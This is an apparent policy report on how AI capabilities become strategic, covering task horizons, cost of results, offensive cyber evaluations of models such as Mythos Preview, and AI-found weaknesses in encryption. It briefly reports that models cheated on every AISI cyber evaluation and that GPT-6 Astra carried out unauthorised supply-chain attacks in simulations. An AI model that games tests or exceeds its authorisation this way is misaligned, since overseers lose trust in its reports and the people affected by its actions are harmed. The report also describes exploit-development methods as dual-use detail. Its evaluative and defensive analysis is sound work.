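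Both measures leave out much of what makes work consequential. METR's tasks are self-contained, so its horizons describe the work of a new contractor, not that of an employee who has known the project for years. Freelance projects have a client's brief and a clear end. Neither measure includes an opponent who tries to deceive the agent, or years of responsibility for the result. Models are also weak at judgment. In METR's November tests, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

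Records from inside AI companies reflect ordinary work more closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its staff use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running trained models. This suggests that, in OpenAI's own work, agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take a few hours, rather than a week.

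In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a much wider gap at 80 percent success. He compares company data with a 26.7-hour horizon that he estimates from general capability scores. His ratios imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The comparison is rough because the 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement and, as Naam acknowledges, some of the tasks that researchers attempt may be impossible for anyone. But even if he has overstated the gap tenfold, agents are much less dependable in real research than the headline horizons suggest.

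### Scale and falling cost

A capability can also become strategic because its owner can afford to use it thousands or millions of times. The price of one attempt matters less than the cost of a result that someone can use:

*cost per successful result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate*

The next table is an illustration that uses three scores from the Remote Labor Index as success rates. It assumes that an attempt costs $20 and that checking the result costs $100 with an expert or $1 with an automatic test. It also assumes that a person would charge $600 for the whole job, the average value of a project in the index.

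| Success rate | Cost per success with expert checks | Cost per success with automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $4,800 | $840 |
| 15.8% | $760 | $133 |
| 41.3% | $290 | $51 |

The agent becomes cheaper than the person once its success rate passes 20 percent with expert checks, or 3.5 percent with automatic checks. The formula assumes that checks catch every bad result and that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. In practice, the agent would fail at some jobs every time. A buyer could instead try the agent once on each job and hire a person whenever it failed, and the break-even point with expert checks would still be 20 percent.

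Expensive checking also makes a better model worth a higher price. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 costs twice as much to use as Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8. If an attempt cost $20 with the older model and $40 with the newer one, and each check cost $100, the cost per success would fall from about $1,450 to $890. The formula also helps explain why attackers can often use an unreliable agent before defenders can. An intruder's failed attempts may cost almost nothing, while a power company has to include the expected cost of a blackout.

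Mitre (2025), of the research organisation RAND, gave an extreme example of scale in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers and available "at the touch of a button". Mitre warned that this could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. No country could train a million experts in a year, and in this scenario a private company would decide what they worked on.

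Whether the company could use them all depends on price as much as on skill. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. A million programmers at that price would cost $23 billion a day, or about $8.4 trillion a year, which no company could pay. This probably overstates the cost per programmer, since $23,000 may pay for many agents at once. At $10 a day each, a million programmers would cost $10 million a day, which a large company could afford.

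Checking the work would be the next limit. If each programmer produced one change a day and a person needed ten minutes to review it, the company would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. It could do without most of them for work that machines can check, such as searching for software flaws.

Running more agents does not enable each one to complete longer tasks. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still a one-hour task done a thousand times. A million agents that can each work dependably for an hour could search a country's software for simple faults, because that work divides easily, but they might still fail to design one new operating system. The sign that scale is making a capability strategic is that the owner is no longer limited by a shortage of skilled workers, but by a shortage of computing power, reviewers or problems that divide into small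 pieces.

### Tools and other skills

A model may be able to do most of a job and still be useless for it because it lacks one skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked models to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. With suitable tools, the models could find the right sequences in online databases but had trouble joining them in the correct order, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. A model that learned only that last skill could then complete the whole design, even if its other abilities had barely changed.

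The missing part may be in the software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model tools, manages its memory and divides up its work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the same model, without retraining, performed with two harnesses in game-like environments that were new to it. With a harness that let the model carry forward its own notes, it scored 62.7 percent at a cost of $26,000. With the other, which preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9 percent for $19,000. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that the best scaffolds raised success on a software test by almost 40 percent in late 2024, though the advantage had narrowed by the time of its report.

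A jump in performance without a new model is therefore a sign of this route. This route also makes testing before release less conclusive, because outsiders may build a better harness months later, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

### Delegated authority

When an AI system has the authority to act, its errors can cause harm directly rather than only through bad advice. A workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts an agent that breaks into a network by itself with a chatbot that advises a human hacker. The agent could use exactly the same techniques that the chatbot describes.

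People can give a model more authority even when the model hasn't improved. A bank may let an agent prepare payments for approval, then later let it send them because staff are tired of approving each one. The UK AI Security Institute's report says that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes activities such as asset transfers. Each decision may be sensible for the bank that makes it, but if many banks choose the same model, the country becomes more exposed because the model could make the same mistake at all of them.

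Authority is also hard to take back. CSET warns that users may lose their skills and come to depend on agents. An operator who could have taken over from the agent in its first year may be unable to do so in its fifth, and may not discover this until the agent fails. A government could recognise this route by checking what the agent may do without approval and whether anyone still practises doing the job without it.

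### A change in who else has the capability

An AI lead of only a few months can make a large difference in how much work a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best private ones. If the time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, doubles every 3.6 months, for example, a model with that lead can complete tasks two to five times as long. This advantage would disappear if a rival copied the leading model, even though the model's own capabilities would not change.

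When access to a capability widens, a state that had a monopoly on it loses an advantage over its rivals. Its own hospitals and small companies may gain a useful tool, but so may criminals. The UK institute found that novices who used frontier models to plan how to recover a virus in the laboratory had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as novices who had only the internet.

Access can also shrink. A country may depend on a foreign model for years without much concern, until the supplier raises its prices, goes bankrupt or has to stop service on its government's orders. When a capability becomes strategic through a change in access, the evidence comes from events outside the model: a release of weights, a theft, a new supplier or the loss of an old one.

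### Does importance arrive suddenly or gradually?

Mitre's testimony allows for both possibilities. He describes a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that its owner could win a decisive advantage with one strike. He also describes a slower shift in military balances as armed forces adopt AI at scale, which would give governments far more time to respond.

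METR's time horizons seem to favour the gradual view, since they have risen along a fairly steady exponential curve. But the smoothness of a curve depends on its units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, where every unit represents the same amount of change. In the cost example, Claude Fable 5 did only 5.7 percent better than Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index, yet it completed almost twice as many freelance projects. Time horizons have the same weakness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

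A capability's importance can also jump even when skill rises smoothly. In the cost illustration, an agent becomes worth using when its success rate rises from 19 to 21 percent. The best score on the Remote Labor Index passed that threshold between mid-2026 and November. A decision about authority can be just as abrupt, because an engineer either connects the agent to the power grid or does not.

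These jumps tend to look more gradual when many organisations are involved, because each has its own costs and tolerance for error and so breaks even at a different time. Armies and ministries are often slow to change even after that point. The gradual view is therefore more convincing for economic strength and most military work. Thresholds matter most where a single user can act immediately and needs to succeed only once, as with an intruder who finds a serious flaw or a spy agency that breaks a rival's code.

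Even a sudden change may give some warning if someone measures the underlying skills. An agent that finishes 37 percent of its 100-step tasks looks unreliable, but it would finish 90 percent if it corrected nine in ten of its remaining errors. A government that pays attention only once agents succeed regularly will have lost much of its time to prepare.

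## How did programming skill become an offensive cyber capability?

In November 2025, the best public AI models could compete with expert teams at hacking puzzles but still needed people to turn a single break-in into a full attack. By April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network by itself. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do this. It attributes the skill to better programming, reasoning and autonomy, which its ordinary customers also pay for.

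### The skills that repair and attack share

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. Finding one is much like ordinary debugging. A programmer fixing a bug that a customer complained about reads the code, guesses where it goes wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and tries again if it was wrong. Someone hunting for vulnerabilities works the same way, but has no complaint to start from and looks for unusual inputs that would make the program fail.

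*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's own technical account, gives an example from FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. One part of the program counts the pieces of a video frame and has no practical upper limit. Another part can store only numbers up to 65,535, and it uses 65,535 itself to mean that no piece is there. Ordinary videos have too few pieces per frame for the conflict to matter, and human reviewers and automated tests missed it for 16 years. Anyone who notices the mismatch knows what to repair and also where to attack.

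An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Writing one is usually harder than finding the flaw. Many flaws only crash a program, and an attacker who wants control has to get past defences designed to prevent this, often by combining several flaws. This work takes many steps, so the reliability that helps an agent finish a large programming project also helps it write exploits.

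Hacking competitions showed the first stage of the change. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 performed in three "capture the flag" contests, where teams break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the hardest, it finished 25th of 368 teams, between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. It solved one encryption puzzle in 35 minutes, while the typical successful human team took almost six hours. But people chose the puzzles, pasted some of them into ChatGPT and sent back error messages when an answer failed. Reworr and colleagues concluded that AI could not yet conduct full cyber operations autonomously, which was a fair reading of the evidence but held for only about five months.

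### Mythos Preview and its predecessor

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues used a simple method to search for flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then each examined one file, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote reports. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

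With this method the model found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old fault cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Costs stayed low partly because a standard tool can confirm memory errors automatically, so experts did not have to check every failed attempt. The model also lowered the skill a user needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

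The larger change was in exploitation. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6, its previous leading model, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. When given flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

That comparison needs some care. According to the model's system card, which describes its testing, the test had 250 trials, starting from 50 groups of known crashes. It used a copy of the browser's engine without the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits were mostly repeated solutions to the same problem. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than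 the older models. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four different flaws to gain control, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared the next month. University researchers built both from real flaws that vendors had already fixed, and ExploitBench keeps some of the defences that the Firefox test left out. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic paper, reports results on both tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

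| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 35 hacking puzzles | 100% | 100% | Anthropic |
| CyberGym: reproducing 1,507 known flaws from descriptions | 67% | 83% | Anthropic |
| ExploitGym: working exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitBench: full control through 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Simulated network attack: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | AISI |

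The two models tie on the first test but differ widely on the third and fourth. Cybench had reached its ceiling, or "saturated", so it could no longer distinguish a model that rarely wrote exploits from one that often did. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years now saturate in months.

As in the plasmid example, one missing step had held the older model back. Opus 4.6 seldom managed to turn flaws into attacks, but Mythos Preview could.

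Outsiders cannot inspect the training to verify Anthropic's claim that nobody aimed for this. "Not explicitly trained" could still describe a model that practised on many programming tasks with a security element. But other evidence fits the company's explanation. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 made a similar, smaller advance at about the same time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete at 4.7 months in February 2026, close to the 4.2 months that AISI derived from METR's data on software tasks. If cyber skill came from a separate effort, the two rates would not need to be so close.

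### Did Anthropic overstate it?

Anthropic had an interest in making its model seem important, and it withheld most of the evidence because software owners had not yet fixed the flaws. It published digital fingerprints of some reports, which would later let anyone confirm that it had those reports in April, but not that the reports were correct. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and given the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them.

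Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June, treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

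Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public without a catastrophe. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version Anthropic's partners received in April. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference between the models.

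The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems. Testers switched off GPT-5.5's safeguards to measure its full ability, but the public version still has them. Epoch AI was also writing only weeks after the release, and a competent intruder may stay hidden for longer. Still, the sceptics have a point about the size of the danger, because a model that can write exploits does not cause a disaster by itself. Someone must also have a reason to do damage, choose a target and get past any defenders.

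Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised.

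The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most closely examined in the world, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is unusually clean and may have had few flaws left to find, so this one case can't settle whether Mythos Preview is better at finding them. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it judged severity better and raised fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who have to read the reports.

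### What government testers found next

AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation was built around industrial control equipment, and no model had solved it before. The newer version kept the same name, so a government that tests only new releases could have missed the improvement.

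Open-weight models followed several months behind closed ones. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI found in July that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. That comparison did not establish whether open-weight models would match the more recent jump in exploitation.

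In July the two institutes jointly tested a later Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it did not gain full control through any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the strongest models did so through about 20. It did complete the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had also completed the attack by then, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Only one model had done this in April, but by August it was fairly common. Reliable exploit-writing had still not spread to the leading open models.

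These simulations are easier than real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, the designers have left a route through it, no defender responds, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Success in them shows that models can attack small, poorly defended organisations, but not that they can break into a well-run bank. Scores may also be too high because models sometimes cheat. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. However, limits on computing power held scores down, since performance was still rising when the models reached those limits.

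Government evidence on models from later in the year is mostly about their behaviour. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In such attacks, an intruder tampers with software that others rely on. AISI's publications up to late October include no score for Astra's hacking ability, so the public evidence on capability ends with the summer's models.

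### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because human reviewers checked the most serious reports before sending them on so that volunteers who maintain free software would not receive thousands at once. But the delay also shows that, although finding a flaw had become easy, confirming it, writing a safe repair and persuading millions of users to install the repair still took time.

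A simple formula gives the number of known flaws that are open to attack at any moment:

*open flaws = flaws found per month × months until users install the fix*

Suppose researchers find 100 serious flaws a month in a group of widely used programs, and users take three months to install each fix. At any time, about 300 known flaws are unpatched. If discoveries rose by 262 percent, as Epoch AI's count did in May, that number would climb to nearly 1,100. To hold it at 300, users would have to install each fix in about 25 days instead of 90. These figures assume that maintainers can keep up. If they can fix only 100 of the 362 flaws found each month, the backlog grows by 262 a month.

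A fix can help an attacker because it shows which lines of code were wrong. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the public identifier of a known flaw and a reference to its fix. The model then wrote a working exploit without further help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. One difficult exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anyone who waits for a monthly maintenance window to install fixes is therefore exposed to attackers who may need only hours to write an exploit.

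Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates and shorter deadlines for installing fixes. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to test a fix before applying it to equipment that patients depend on, and a power company may have to shut equipment down to install one. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US congressional committee, Meserole (2026) expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to suffer most. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because the reward did not justify the effort, but cheap automated attacks make them more attractive targets.

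AI can also speed up repairs by removing duplicate reports, drafting fixes and helping move old systems onto safer software. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 18 unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Reworr and colleagues. The systems repaired 11 of them without human help but could not fix the other seven.

In the long run, defenders may gain the advantage. Carlini and colleagues compare AI with fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random inputs until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The curl result gives this view some support, because a better AI scanner found little in a program that several others had already examined. The argument works best for software with active maintainers who can check new code before releasing it, and hardly applies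 to an old device whose maker has gone out of business, because no one will issue a fix.

### Could coding scores have given warning?

Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He told Congress that the new cyber capabilities followed a long trend and "should not have come as a surprise". His main evidence was a February 2025 paper, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). The paper used a straight line to predict models' ratings from their release dates, taking the ratings from a public contest where people choose the better of two answers. It then used an S-shaped curve to predict scores on particular tests from those ratings. It predicted that in January 2026 the best agents would score 87 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing reported faults in real software.

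The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80 percent, and Mythos Preview reached 93 percent in April, so the forecast was roughly right. Meserole cites only the coding half of the forecast, but Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best score on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, would be 66 percent in January 2026. Opus 4.6, released in February, solved every puzzle in Anthropic's slightly smaller set. The method had slightly overestimated coding but badly underestimated hacking. Its designers had warned that its forecasts might be too low because it left out the gains from giving models more computing power to reason with.

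CAISI's tests from July 2026 allow a more direct check, because they put coding and cyber scores side by side (in percent):

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified: repairing reported faults | PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | ExploitBench: building exploits | CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
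| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

SWE-Bench Verified, the best-known coding test, is a poor guide to offensive cyber capability. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on it but does worse on both cyber tests. PortBench, a harder coding test that CAISI keeps private, puts the four models in the same order as ExploitBench does. Four models are too few to prove a rule, but SWE-Bench Verified may be a worse guide because developers can tune their models to a public test and because scores near the top of an easy test bunch together. Even on PortBench, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are only two points apart, compared with more than sixteen on ExploitBench.

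A government could therefore have seen the direction of change well in advance from coding scores. The flaws that AI agents found in real software were more specific evidence. One agent found and repaired a flaw in the SQLite database in the summer of 2024, and by August 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 unknown flaws in widely used software. Together with the results of the hacking contests that November, this public evidence gave a government good reason to expect that better programming models would soon be useful to attackers.

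The timing was much harder to predict. Opus 4.6 was among the best programming models but failed at nearly every exploit, so its coding scores were little help in predicting how well the next model would exploit flaws. Tests of the steps between finding a flaw and gaining control would have been more informative, but ExploitBench, which scores 16 such steps, appeared only after Mythos Preview. Even a forecaster who had measured cyber skill directly and extended Epoch AI's trend would have expected a model as good at exploitation as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, seven months after Anthropic announced it.

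## How did mathematical skill become a threat to encryption?

Users can fix a software flaw by installing an update, but a weakness in the mathematics behind a cipher is harder to deal with. It can leave data open to attack even when a program carries out the cipher perfectly, so the owner has to replace the cipher itself and often the devices that use it. During 2026, AI models found several such weaknesses. Most affected weakened or outdated ciphers, or were impractical to exploit, but Anthropic and OpenAI each found some in cryptography that now protects the internet. Neither company has said which systems are affected.

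### Why encryption depends on hard problems

Two people who already share a secret key can use a symmetric cipher such as AES, which encrypts and decrypts messages with the same key. A shopper and an online shop start without a shared key, so they have to agree on one over a connection that others can read. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. It also provides digital signatures, which show who issued a message or software update and that nobody has altered it.

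Public-key systems rely on calculations that are easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, very hard in the other. RSA, which dates from 1978, uses multiplication. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but recovering the two factors takes longer. The obvious method is to divide 3,233 by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime until one divides it evenly, which takes 16 attempts. Real RSA keys contain numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes this method impractical.

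A better method can greatly shorten the search. The seventeenth-century mathematician Pierre de Fermat looked for a square that exceeds the target by another square. His method works on the first attempt for 3,233, because the first square above it, 57² or 3,249, exceeds it by 16, or 4². So 3,233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4) × (57 + 4) = 53 × 61. The method is fast only when the factors are close together, and well-designed programs choose factors that are far apart. But nobody has proved that a fast general method is impossible. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, points out that the main evidence that RSA is secure is that people have studied factoring for about 350 years without finding a fast general method.

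Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different hard problem and needs shorter keys. Cryptographers measure a system's strength by the number of steps in the best known attack, which for a 256-bit curve is about 2^128. The discovery of a better attack can suddenly lower that number without any change to the software.

A large enough quantum computer would solve both the RSA and the elliptic-curve problems quickly, though no such machine exists yet. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) defines post-quantum cryptography as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The algorithms run on ordinary computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, released its first three in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of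 dimensions. Finding a grid point close to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds.

### HAWK, AES and old RSA keys

The first results came in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking had alarmed officials, to improve attacks on two cryptographic schemes. One was HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate to become a post-quantum standard. The other was a shortened form of AES that repeats its scrambling step fewer times than the real cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

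The HAWK attack shows roughly how much a better algorithm can achieve. The table uses Anthropic's estimates, which The Hacker News (2026) reported. Estimates for the smallest version are in units of attack work, and those for the other versions are in basic computing operations.

| Version | Cost before | Cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4 trillion times |
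| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 8 × 10^31 times |

A computer that performed a billion units of work a second would need less than five minutes to recover a HAWK-256 key with the new method, compared with 585 years with the old one. The two larger versions remain out of reach because 2^108 units of work is still too much to carry out. The model took about 60 hours to develop and verify the attack. The attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general.

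In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. Keys of this length are outdated. In its December guidance, the NSA recommends at least 3,072 bits for systems that still need RSA and accepts 2,048 only for some older equipment. The findings are therefore mainly a problem for owners who never upgraded.

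### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The most prominent describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use. These lattices have an extra algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient. The other three support the security of unstructured lattices, a slower alternative.

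The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it needs grows faster than in a polynomial-time attack but slower than in an exponential one. In a polynomial-time attack, the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³, and the attack usually becomes practical eventually. In an exponential attack, the number of steps may double each time *n* rises by one. In a quasi-polynomial attack, the power itself rises slowly as *n* does.

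| Problem size *n* | Polynomial: *n*^3 | Quasi-polynomial: *n*^(log₂ *n*) | Exponential: 2^*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^12 | 2^16 | 2^16 |
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

These formulas leave out the multipliers found in real attacks. If, for illustration, the exponent in the third column were 20 times larger, the quasi-polynomial attack would take 2^1,280 steps at *n* = 256. It would be far slower than the exponential attack at that size, and would become faster only once *n* passed about 2,600.

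Some members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, had seen the drafts from 16 November onward. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's attack needs vastly more computation against the NIST standards than older attacks, which are already infeasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Both standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding lattice components, whereas the attack's advantage appears only as *n* grows.

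Many security specialists thought the papers received far too much attention. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a backlash from experts who noted that useful quantum computers are still years away and that RSA was unaffected. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, calls the result completely theoretical in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He finds the papers mildly reassuring because they show that AI companies are attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this result is the best they have found.

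The complaint is fair about the publicity, which followed a weekend of rumours that an AI company had broken widely used encryption, but less fair about the papers. Anthropic itself wrote that the papers had no practical consequences for today's systems and only lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a CIRG member at Cornell, told Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, that an attacker would need a computer much larger than the observable universe. He still took the work seriously because it contained algorithmic ideas that were new to cryptographers. CIRG expects improvements soon, though nobody can say whether they will ever threaten a real system. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. These attacks take slightly less than exponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation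 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an old assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

Valsorda's reassurance depends on how much effort went into the models' attacks, which outsiders cannot judge from the successful ones alone. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish their failures too, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

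The more serious findings are secret. On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said that the statement did not refer to the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Many readers had assumed that it did.

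Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from the NSA's guidance. Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of web connections, are broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA tells operators to look for every curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, and does not list RSA alongside them. It also permits combining an older curve with ML-KEM, which it previously advised against, and Valsorda takes this as a sign of haste. He thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers,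 because a new quantum attack would pose little danger without a quantum computer to run it on.

A larger curve might survive a new method that breaks a smaller one. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes 2^n steps and a new method cuts n by a third. Breaking a 256-bit curve would then take about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128, which a rich state might one day manage. Breaking P-384 would take 2^128 steps instead of 2^192, as many as people had believed the 256-bit curve required.

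The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not call any of the listed methods broken, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems. Part of the list may therefore just repeat existing policy. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he trusts that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, is broken. But cryptographers call a cipher broken when any attack beats its promised strength, even if the attack is impractical. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Bellovin, on SMBlog, reads the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. Given what Google DeepMind found, that applies at most to the longer keys.

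### New advice and old deadlines

The agencies agree that the remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography sooner. The NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately, list everywhere they use vulnerable cryptography and buy equipment that can change algorithms later. NIST (2026) remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's reported results, but urged organisations to accelerate the move "aggressively", starting with high-risk systems. It also plans to bring forward the dates for retiring older standards. Soghoian objects that NIST named no vulnerable algorithm in its statement and seems to have addressed only the published lattice work.

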